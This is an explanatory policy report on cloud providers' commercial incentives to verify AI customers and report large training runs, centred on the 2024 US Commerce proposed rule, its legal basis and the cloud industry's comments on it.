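# Do Cloud Providers Have a Commercial Reason to Screen AI Customers and Report Large Training Runs?

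## What would customer screening and training-run reporting require of a cloud provider?

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and networking over the internet, and their customers run their own software on it, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). AI developers have become some of their biggest customers. Training a large AI model, which means adjusting it on huge amounts of data until it performs well, takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and many developers would rather rent those chips than buy them. Since 2023, US officials and researchers have tried to use this dependence to oversee AI development. They have proposed that cloud companies check who rents their AI chips, as banks check who opens an account, a practice known as know-your-customer (KYC). They have also proposed that cloud companies file a training-run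 report, which tells the government that a customer is using, or will use, enough computing power to train a very large model. Both duties can cost a company revenue, which raises the question of when a profit-seeking provider would carry them out.

### How AI computing power reaches a customer

Several companies usually stand between a chip and the developer who trains a model on it. At a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, Nvidia supplies the chips, Oracle owns them, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe, a data center developer, is putting up the buildings for Oracle and OpenAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and company filings. Its profile of the campus, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion and the computing capacity at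 the equivalent of about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though Oracle is often included. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Some customers buy instead from a reseller, which rents capacity from a cloud company and sells it on, sometimes in another country. The company running the chips may then know only the reseller and not its customers.

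A company can be both a cloud provider and a cloud customer. Microsoft rents from Nebius under a contract worth $17.4 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Demand Is Fueling the Rise of Neoclouds*. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta train mostly on chips they own, so for most of their training there is no outside customer to screen. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent nearly all the computing capacity they use, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and about 1.2 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

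A small customer opens an account and rents machines on demand, paying by the second or the hour, while a large one reserves capacity in advance. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. They suspected that providers already run something like a KYC check at that point to make sure they get paid. This is a limited commercial reason to screen, because a provider worried about an unpaid bill wants to know whether the customer is solvent but has much less reason to ask who ultimately owns the customer or what the chips are for.

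### Why regulators look to the provider

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulating AI through hardware because chips, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, are hard to copy and easy to count. Training at the largest scale needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, so an outsider can detect it. The owner can control who uses the machines. Computing power can be measured, so a regulator can write a specific amount into a rule. Only a few companies supply the chips.

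Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that wanted to know about most large training runs would therefore have few companies to ask. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that newer training methods are weakening this reasoning somewhat, because they need far less data traffic between chips and could in theory spread a large run over many smaller sites.

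A supplier that rents out chips also keeps some control that it would lose by selling them. Heim and Egan (2023) made this point in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, addressed to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. A government can decide which country a chip goes to first, but it then has little say over who buys the chip next and none over what the owner computes on it. A cloud provider can keep checking a customer's identity throughout the rental, knows from its billing how much computing the customer uses, and can cut off the service at any time. Heim and Egan concluded that BIS should leave most Chinese customers on American clouds, where providers could watch them, and bar only those on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that need a license to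 receive controlled technology. They feared that a wider ban would send the rest to less regulated sellers. This approach depends on providers checking their customers and cutting them off when the rules require it.

### Two duties and the customers they touch

Identity screening and training-run reporting often appear together in policy papers, but they fall on different customers and need different information.

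To screen a customer, a provider must establish who the customer is, who owns it, and whether the provider may legally serve it. The work grows with the number of accounts. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify every foreign customer, including one who rents a single ordinary server for an afternoon. Most such small accounts have nothing to do with AI, and each brings in little money. A determined impostor can also fake much of what a provider normally collects, such as a billing address or a computer's apparent location.

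A training-run report covers an activity that very few customers are large enough to carry out. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total measures the size of a training run. A provider can estimate that total by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each, the share of that speed the customer achieves, and the running time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reaching the threshold would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. On the same assumptions, the Abilene campus would reach it in under a week. The number of reportable runs may therefore have grown considerably since 2023, but the number of customers able to start one remains small.

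Screening is therefore harder with small customers, and reporting is harder with large ones. A provider has almost no trouble identifying its largest tenants (Oracle knows who OpenAI is), but it may not want to tell the government about their work. Thousands of small foreign accounts have nothing to report, so the provider's effort goes into finding out who holds them. The two duties overlap in one difficult case, when a large customer rents through a shell company or a reseller to hide its real owner. The provider then has to identify the owner correctly before a report is of any use.

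For most of this period, US law required neither customer screening nor training-run reporting. In spring 2026, cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they knew, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The fellow thought providers probably knew something about their largest customers, but that this "informal awareness" was no substitute for a system of checks. In November 2026, BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A provider can hardly comply without knowing who its customers' parent companies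 are.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Much of the later debate goes back to two papers with overlapping authors. In the first, Egan and Heim asked the US government to require KYC above a threshold of computing power. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train by one estimate. That would have covered only a handful of models. They expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

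Cloud providers already bill for chips by the hour, and they can convert chip-hours into FLOP to track how close a customer is to the threshold. The provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer reached it, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or hold at least a quarter of it). It would check these against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. A customer who reached the threshold without passing these checks would lose access. Afterwards, the provider would keep watching for changes, such as usage that looked like training when the customer had described another purpose.

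Reporting in this scheme depends mostly on who the customer is. The provider would notify the government of customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim listed possible signs, including being on the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, and funding from unclear sources. Only one of their signs, a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the time needed, resembles a rule for reporting large training runs. An American developer with known owners could train a model of the usual frontier size without its provider having to report it.

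Egan and Heim thought the burden on providers would be light, because few customers would cross the threshold and the companies serving them had staff to spare. They also pointed to "industry goodwill". Microsoft had itself called for KYC in *Governing AI* (2023), a policy report by its president, Brad Smith, and several large providers had made public commitments on AI safety. This is weak evidence of willingness, because a company can sincerely support a rule that would also bind its competitors and still be slow to apply it to a customer it wants to keep. Egan and Heim also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They wanted rewards for whistleblowers and heavy penalties, since American banks had largely ignored their own reporting duties until the fines began. They also saw a commercial cost to providers. If the United States acted alone,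 customers who valued privacy might move to providers in countries with lighter rules.

The second paper, by Heim and colleagues, widened the job. It gave providers four roles in the oversight of AI:

- As a *securer*, the provider protects the data center, and the models and data inside it, against theft and attack.
- As a *record keeper*, it stores information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a model back to its developer after an accident.
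- As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities and whether their use of the chips fits what they have declared.
- As an *enforcer*, it limits or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules.

Heim and colleagues treated reporting separately from all four. They argued that in many cases a provider should keep its records and hand them over only when the law compels it, for instance under a warrant. They gave a large training run as an example of a case where regulators might require providers to report without waiting for a request. The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to report large training runs by foreign customers only, and it left American developers to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify large American customers too, so that the government could check a developer's report against its cloud provider's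 records.

Each role on the list is less attractive to a business than the one before it. Customers want security and will pay for it, and Heim and colleagues noted that providers already have strong business reasons to supply it. Record keeping costs little extra because providers already need usage data to bill customers. Verification brings in no money and may irritate customers who have done nothing wrong, and enforcement means deliberately giving up revenue.

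Heim and colleagues mostly examined whether providers could do these things, and they were optimistic. Their views on whether providers would want to were mixed. They imagined providers writing safety conditions into their terms of service and enforcing them without any law. But they also observed that providers set their own prices and choose their own customers, and so need supervision themselves. They were most doubtful about providers that are part of the same company as a developer or have close financial ties to one. They wrote that such pairs have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from fast progress. Microsoft, which asked for KYC in 2023, is an obvious example. It holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, by O'Brien's account, and was once its only cloud supplier.

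*Beyond Training* (2026), which examines how governments might oversee models once they are in use, builds on both papers. It notes that KYC is simpler for training, where the customers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs. Losing these customers would also hurt a provider the most.

The provider has a conflict of interest because it must refuse customers who would pay it, or report them to the government. A hyperscaler loses little by closing one small foreign account. A neocloud may depend on a single large contract for both its income and its borrowing terms, and it would have to question that customer if the customer's ownership looked doubtful. At Abilene, Oracle would have to check what OpenAI reports about its training runs, and Epoch AI lists no other user for the site.

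## What did the 2024 US proposed rule ask for, and what became of it?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those customers' large AI training runs. The proposal did not cover American developers such as OpenAI. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order against hackers. The reporting requirement was added later under a separate order, and only that requirement lost its legal basis in 2025.

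### From rented servers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them to attack American targets, and move on before investigators can obtain records through the courts. Hackers who buy through a foreign reseller are even harder to trace. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services in Foreign Countries* (2021) reported that many people saw the order as a response to the SolarWinds hack, which had reached US government agencies through a supplier's software. Robert O'Brien (2021), then Trump's national security adviser, said the order closed a security "loophole".

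The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. It gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers.

Commerce took three years to turn the 2021 order into a proposed rule. The Department of Commerce (2021) issued an advance notice in September 2021, which drew 21 comments. A draft of the proposal reached the White House for review in August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows such reviews. Commerce's regulatory agenda that fall still described the draft as carrying out the 2021 order alone. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, while the draft was under review. The new order added the training-run reports and required Commerce to make foreign resellers verify their own customers.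 The AI provisions therefore probably went into the draft in the last three months before publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published the proposal on January 29, 2024, under the same title as the 2021 order.

### Checking foreign customers

The rule would have required each provider to have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), setting out how it identifies customers and what it does when it cannot. Any US person or company that rents out infrastructure counted as a provider, whatever its size. This included American resellers, though they could adopt the CIP of the company whose capacity they sold. The rule covered free trials, virtual servers and whole machines, as well as some services not usually considered cloud computing, such as the networks that keep copies of websites close to their visitors.

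The proposed rule did not count foreign subsidiaries of American companies as providers. Commerce excluded them after commenters objected that the 2021 order did not cover them. A subsidiary that resold capacity from an account with its parent could still have come under the rules for foreign resellers.

Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers, but they cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The CIP would therefore have needed a way to determine whether each customer, and each of its beneficial owners, was a US person. If all of them were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account. The American subsidiary of a large foreign company with many shareholders would have been a hard case. The subsidiary is a US person, and it might have no individual owner with a quarter of it, which was one test of a beneficial owner. The other test was "substantial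 control", and Commerce was still asking the public how to define it.

From a foreign customer, the provider had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- for a company, where it was incorporated and who its beneficial owners were
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached the account, with the date and time of each visit.

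The 2021 order also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce dropped them as too burdensome. The list did not cover what the customer planned to use the machines for.

The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The CIP had to specify when the provider would turn a customer away, and what a customer could do with an account while checks continued. The provider had to keep records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. Commerce let each provider choose verification methods to suit its size, products and risks. This kept the burden down, but it also let a provider worried about losing sales pick the lightest checks it could defend. Some commenters had already warned in 2021 that skilled hackers would get past identity checks.

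### Resellers, certification and the way out

The proposed rule would have barred a provider from working with foreign resellers that did not run their own customer identification program (CIP). If evidence showed that a reseller had no working CIP, or was making no honest effort to stop hackers, the provider would have had to start closing the reseller's account. Once it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

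The proposal also required providers to certify every year that their CIPs complied. A new provider had to certify before it opened its first foreign account. The certification had to give the number of customers, a list of all foreign resellers, and a description of the tools the provider used to detect large AI training runs. It also had to give the number of foreign accounts the provider had been unable to verify and the date it would close each one. Commerce could demand to see any CIP within ten days, carry out its own assessment, or request an audit.

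Providers could apply for an exemption from most of these duties. To qualify, a provider would have to run an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, which would monitor account behavior and rely less on checking documents at sign-up. The provider would list "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them by questioning the customer, closing the account or calling the police. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. Commerce would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped criminal investigations and had joined an industry consortium that shared data on abuse. Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

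The exemption would have let a provider keep its sign-up form short. It would probably have suited the hyperscalers best, because they already employ people to look for hijacked accounts and stolen credit cards. A smaller company might have had to build such a team from nothing, although the consortium was supposed to lend smaller members tools and expertise.

### Special measures and penalties

The proposal also set out how Commerce could order providers to refuse business, using two "special measures" from the 2021 order. The first would apply to a country where significant numbers of people were using American cloud services for hacking, or reselling them to hackers. Commerce could prohibit accounts for customers in that country or attach conditions to them. The second would apply to a foreign person or company with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary of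 Commerce would have to consider whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. A measure would lapse after a year unless Commerce extended it. The proposal's preamble had measures taking effect after 30 days, but its rule text gave providers at least 180.

Both measures required evidence of hacking, so Commerce could not have used them against a foreign company just for training a powerful model. Its powers in that case were weaker. After assessing a provider's compliance, it could recommend steps to reduce the risk, or review the provider's transactions under separate rules on technology supply chains.

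The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Because the civil maximum could rise with the value of the transaction, it would have been $1 billion on a $500 million contract. For an account that brings in $50 a month, the $250,000 maximum would have applied, which far exceeds any profit from ignoring the rule. The deterrent effect would have depended on how often Commerce discovered violations, and its main regular source of information was to be the providers' own certifications.

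### The training-run report

The proposed rule put the AI reporting requirement in a separate section, which the exemption did not cover. An exempt provider could have relaxed its checks on ordinary foreign accounts but would still have had to identify any foreign customer training a large enough model.

The duty began when a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction with or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of such a model. This is a knowledge standard, a legal test under which a seller is liable only if it knew, or had strong reason to know, of the conduct. Commerce borrowed its version from export-control law. Under that version, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts.

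Commerce gave examples of transactions that a provider would have to report. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud, with reason to believe that the foreign company will spend them on training. In a third, a model seems too small to qualify at first, but changes during training give the provider reason to think it will. The reporting duty would then start partway through the job, so a provider would have to keep monitoring large customers after signing a contract.

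The proposed rule gave the provider 15 days to report. A foreign reseller also had 15 days to report to the provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The provider had to suspend service to any reseller that still failed to comply after a warning.

The report had to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected start and end dates, and the model of AI chip. A provider could work out most of this from its contract and billing records. The report also had to cover the policies protecting the finished model against theft, and any security incident in the previous four years that had given someone unauthorized access to a model's source code or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A provider renting out bare machines would normally have to ask the customer about these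 things, so reporting would depend on the customer's cooperation and the customer would know about it. The proposal did not require the provider to stop the run or wait for permission. The provider could file the report and keep the revenue, unless the customer left because of the report.

The reporting duty covered large models that might help someone carry out hacking and related abuse, but Commerce did not specify how large. Its examples of abuse ranged from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. Commerce would later publish the technical conditions for deciding which models qualified, and update them as the technology changed. It said these might include an amount of computing power, but the proposal gave no number, not even the executive order's 10^26 FLOP. A provider in 2024 therefore could not have worked out how many of its customers it would have to report.

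### What Commerce thought it would cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The low figure is a core group of cloud providers, in a market that Commerce described as dominated by four large ones. The high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country with at least one establishment, though Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services at all. Total costs came to between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. Most of that range reflects uncertainty about the number of companies. The costs per company were small:

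| Task | Cost per company | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $1,806 | Once |
| Writing a CIP | $9,440 | Once |
| Teaching foreign resellers about the rule | $15,730 | Once |
| Checking new foreign accounts | $3,894 to $38,940 | Yearly |
| Updating the CIP | $4,872 to $39,624 | Yearly |
| Certifying to Commerce | $1,729 to $3,617 | Yearly |
| Handling reseller and AI training reports | $4,084 to $11,000 | Yearly |

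Even at the high end, these figures add up to about $27,000 once and $93,000 a year, which no hyperscaler would notice.

Commerce's estimates count only the working hours of operations managers and lawyers, leaving out identity-checking software and secure storage for the records. They assume each provider opens between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that need checking, which looks far too low for the largest clouds. Commerce put each check at 20 minutes, or about $39. At that price, a provider that opened 500,000 foreign accounts a year would spend nearly $20 million. The calculation also omits existing foreign customers, although the preamble says providers would collect information from them too. Commerce allowed an average of 20 minutes for reporting a training run, which seems too short for a form that covers four years of a customer's security incidents.

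Commerce's cost estimate includes no figure for lost sales. Some customers would give up at a longer sign-up form or move to a foreign provider. Providers would also lose resellers that failed to comply, along with those resellers' customers, and a special measure could close off a whole country. Commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that special measures would send business abroad, and the proposal kept the 2021 order's requirement that the Secretary consider competitive harm before imposing one. For a large provider, lost sales are the biggest gap in the estimate, since losing a single major foreign customer could cost far more than all the paperwork.

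Commerce said it lacked the data to put a value on the proposed rule's benefits. Most would have gone to hacking victims and to national security, so providers would have paid for checks that mainly protected other people.

### What became of the proposal

Comments closed on April 29, 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the proposal had "fatal flaws". Commerce had planned to give providers about a year to comply after it issued a final rule, but it did not issue one before the Biden administration left office.

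Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, but left his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, in place. In March 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the underlying emergency for another year. The notice still lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures addressing the emergency and records the revocation of Executive Order 14110.

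The identity checks therefore still have a legal basis, and Commerce could in principle finish that half of the rule. The order that called for training-run reports has been revoked, and the 2021 order does not mention AI, so a new reporting requirement would probably need a fresh instruction from the president or Congress. It is less clear whether Commerce could still require foreign resellers to run a CIP. It derived that duty from the revoked order, but the 2021 order also calls for ways to verify a "sub-lessee", which might be enough to support it.

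Commerce has shown little sign that it intends to go ahead. Its *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, which dates from July according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan in 2026* (2026), covers the rules the department expected to work on through October 2026. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the entries that affect international trade, and its summary does not list the cloud proposal among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The firm's summary of the spring 2025 agenda does not list it either. One item there sounds similar, but it deals with cloud services from companies controlled by foreign adversaries, not with the foreign customers of American clouds. These summaries are only suggestive, because the firm may have left out rules it did not consider trade-related.

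No official notice withdrawing the proposal or statement from Commerce about its fate has turned up. As of December 2026 the proposal appears dormant, and no American provider has had to run a CIP or file a training-run report under it.

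## What did the cloud industry say about the proposed rule?

Commerce received 522 submissions on its proposal, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Cloud companies large and small objected to the identity checks and asked Commerce to drop them or limit them to far fewer customers. They objected less strongly to the training-run report. Most of their trade groups wanted it moved to a separate rule and rewritten, and one supported the idea behind it.

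Amazon and Microsoft filed comments, but the industry made much of its case through trade groups. BSA (2024) wrote for 39 software companies, including Microsoft and Oracle. CCIA, whose members include major American cloud companies, filed *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). Voci (2024) signed the letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents both cloud companies and their business customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) represents web hosts, data centers and sellers of domain names, most of them small or medium-sized. CCIA (2024) also signed a joint letter with the Chamber, the coalition and eight other groups, including German and Japanese industry bodies.

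### Objections about revenue

The Commerce Department had estimated that checking one new account would cost about $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single KYC review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Those figures are a poor guide to ordinary cloud accounts. Nearly all the banks had at least 500 KYC staff, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, so each employee finished at most about eight a month. That pace suggests the clients were companies with complicated ownership, whereas a provider could use an automated passport scan to check someone renting a $50 server. The bank figures are a much better guide to the cost of checking a foreign company that rents thousands of AI chips, but even $4,500 is negligible compared with a contract of that size.

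The coalition made a stronger case about start-up costs. Most sign-up pages collect only what a provider needs to take payment. To verify identity documents, a provider would have to hire a specialist vendor, rebuild its sign-up process around the vendor's checks, and set up secure storage for the results. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. The estimate comes from a single unnamed company with a reason to overestimate, but Commerce had not counted the engineering work at all.

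The coalition also told Commerce that providers rarely, if ever, ask who owns a business customer. This qualifies Egan and Heim's guess that sales teams already run something like a KYC check on large orders. Sales teams may well check a customer's credit to make sure the provider gets paid, but providers apparently don't trace owners for that reason.

Commerce had asked whether customers should be able to use an account before the provider finished verifying it. BSA wanted this allowed because it worried that foreign competitors would not make customers wait. Allowing it would have made the rule much less useful against hackers. Voci cited a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2023 took 62 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine they broke into. An attacker might therefore be finished with a rented server before the provider had finished its checks.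 A large training run, however, lasts long enough for a provider to let it start and still identify the customer in time.

Most trade groups warned that customers would leave for foreign clouds. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Amazon's cloud division gave the same warning and added that some customers might return to less secure machines on their own premises. NetChoice (2024), a trade group for online businesses, said "many customers" might move abroad. Voci pointed to Chinese cloud providers, which he accused of selling below cost in emerging markets to win customers.

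BSA, CCIA, the Chamber and the coalition didn't estimate how many customers would leave or how much those customers spend. A small business that needs a web server might plausibly leave, since it can find a foreign host in minutes and avoid the passport scan. But a developer who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has fewer alternatives, because a handful of American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

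Supporters of the rule shared part of the worry. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), backed the proposal with reservations. In their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they warned that checks by American providers alone would not keep malicious actors off cloud services, and they urged BIS to agree on matching requirements with US allies. Customers would then gain little by switching to a provider in an allied country, though they could still use a Chinese one.

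### Objections about customers' rights

The identity checks would have made providers collect personal details from people who had done nothing wrong and keep those details for two years after an account closed. CCIA warned of "additional difficulties" under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which tells companies to collect no more personal data than they need. BSA wanted to cut the retention period to 90 days. European law lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from European law, so an American rule would not have been enough by itself. CCIA did not say the checks would be banned outright, however, and providers might have been able to justify them as a way of preventing abuse.

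The trade groups also worried about access to the European market. In July 2023 the European Commission had approved a new framework that let personal data flow freely to participating American companies. CCIA and its co-signers feared that customers would think the US government was making providers gather data for the police, and that this would strain the framework. Voci described draft EU security standards that would have made foreign cloud providers keep and process data inside the EU. He feared the American rule would help the governments pushing for those standards.

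On this point the providers' commercial interest matches their customers' interest in privacy. The privacy argument still deserves consideration, because groups with no cloud services to sell made it too. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that the rule would create targets for malicious actors. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) worried about people who rent a server to store their own photos and documents. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about collecting and disclosing users' information, though that alliance includes technology companies as well as human rights groups. The argument is much weaker for a company training a frontier model, because it has trade secrets to protect but little personal privacy.

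Some companies could also have a commercial reason to favor broad identity checks. The coalition cited an earlier filing in which the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, argued that web hosting and domain registration should count as infrastructure services. The studios presumably wanted to know who runs the sites that pirate their films.

The proposed report on training runs raised a separate problem under American law. The Stored Communications Act bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena, unless one of a few exceptions applies. BSA said the government would need a subpoena for the customer's name, address and payment details, and a court order for details of the training run, or a warrant if those details revealed the content of communications.

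BSA doubted that any of the exceptions applied. But one exception covers disclosures the customer has agreed to, so a provider might be able to include that consent in its contracts for large clusters of chips. A provider would hesitate to add such a clause if the customer could get the same chips from a competitor without it.

### Objections about feasibility

Many commenters predicted that criminals would pass the identity checks. CCIA listed stolen identities, hijacked accounts and faked internet addresses as ways to do this, and warned that the rule would expand the market for stolen identities. The trade groups relied heavily on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The committee concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse.

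That conclusion is weaker than the comments make it look. The committee's members come from the industry that the rule would regulate, and they said nobody had briefed them on rigorous studies of the tradeoffs. They also left room for identity checks later, once the industry had agreed on best practices against abuse. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was right that Commerce had no good evidence that the checks would work, but the rule's critics didn't have good evidence that they would fail either.

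Some of the coalition's requests would have made evasion easier. It wanted providers to be able to treat anyone who signed up from an American internet address as American, though it warned in the same filing that criminals disguise their addresses. It also wanted providers to be able to satisfy the ownership rule for a foreign company by asking the customer twice and then once a year, even if the customer never replied. A provider facing fines of $250,000 has a fair reason to want clear limits on its liability, but these limits would have let through any foreign developer who used a shell company and didn't answer the provider's questions.

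Stolen identities matter less for large training runs. A thief can open a small account with someone else's passport, but a customer negotiating for thousands of chips would more likely hide behind a shell company or a reseller.

The trade groups were worried about resellers. BSA objected that a provider cannot see inside a reseller's business, and so cannot judge whether the reseller is making an honest effort to stop hackers. It asked Commerce to drop that test. Providers would not have had to inspect every reseller constantly, because the duty to close a reseller's account would have begun only when they received evidence of a problem. But they would still have had to decide how much evidence was enough, knowing that closing the account would lose them a paying partner and keeping it open could bring a fine.

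The coalition said that resellers guard their customer lists, and that a reseller would risk undercutting its own business by giving its list to its supplier. The proposal would have removed much of this risk by letting foreign resellers keep their own customer records. But a reseller reporting a training run would still have had to name the customer to its supplier, and resellers would least want to lose customers that large.

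BSA, CCIA and the Chamber preferred the proposed exemption, which would let providers run a program to deter abuse instead of checking identities. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, also saw potential in the exemption if Commerce gave providers time to set up a program and a fair process before revoking an exemption (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024). The coalition liked the principle but thought the proposed version might be more work than the identity checks.

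The preference for monitoring behavior seems to conflict with what some providers told Commerce about training runs. The coalition wrote that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers and have no staff who could judge whether an AI model met Commerce's technical conditions. But it also argued that rented servers are safer than a criminal's own computer because the provider controls them and can detect abuse. Both claims can be true if a provider watches outward signs, such as unusual traffic, without looking inside the customer's software.

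Providers may be able to report a training run using only what they can observe from the outside. On behalf of the Chamber, Voci acknowledged that a provider can normally see how much computing power a customer uses, on what type of chip, and over what period. He objected to reporting on the customer's training methods and security. CCIA and its co-signers made a similar distinction.

The trade groups proposed different ways of narrowing the report:

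| Group | Who would supply the information | What would trigger a report |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | The foreign customer would report, and the provider would check that it had | A set amount of computing power, such as 10^26 FLOP |
| US Chamber of Commerce (Voci) | The provider, covering only the computing power and type of hardware | For example, 10^26 FLOP within three months, on export-controlled AI chips, by a customer in a country of concern |
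| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | The provider, relying on the customer's own statement about its model | Technical conditions that Commerce would first publish for comment |

Feldgoise and Dohmen also wanted a computing threshold, which BIS would adjust over time. BSA acknowledged that a threshold would miss powerful small models and might cover customers who use a lot of computing power for other purposes. Voci wanted a time limit on the threshold so that long-standing customers would not reach it through years of ordinary use. But a three-month limit would miss slower training runs. If 60,000 H100 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 30,000 could do the same training in 180 days without triggering a report.

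The coalition's version would have protected providers most but given the government the least information. A developer could give a false statement, and its provider would have met its duty by accepting it. BSA's version also depends on the customer, but the provider would at least notice if a very large user had filed nothing. BSA's version would also have spared providers from reporting on their own customers, which would help them commercially and make it easier to comply with the Stored Communications Act.

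### Microsoft's support for KYC

Microsoft had publicly asked for KYC only months before Commerce published its proposal. In his May 2023 policy paper, Smith called for "KY3C", a duty to know one's cloud, customers and content. "Knowing one's cloud" meant that developers of powerful models should use licensed data centers. "Knowing one's customers" was a duty for whichever company dealt with them directly, in cases such as "sensitive uses". "Knowing one's content" meant labeling AI-generated material, which is unrelated to renting out chips.

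In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) repeated this support in a list of voluntary commitments. It also suggested "one possible approach" similar to the training-run report, in which a regulator would be notified of any heavy use of computing power that looked like a large training run and would investigate further. The suggestion appears among the duties of data center operators, so Microsoft presumably expected them to do the reporting.

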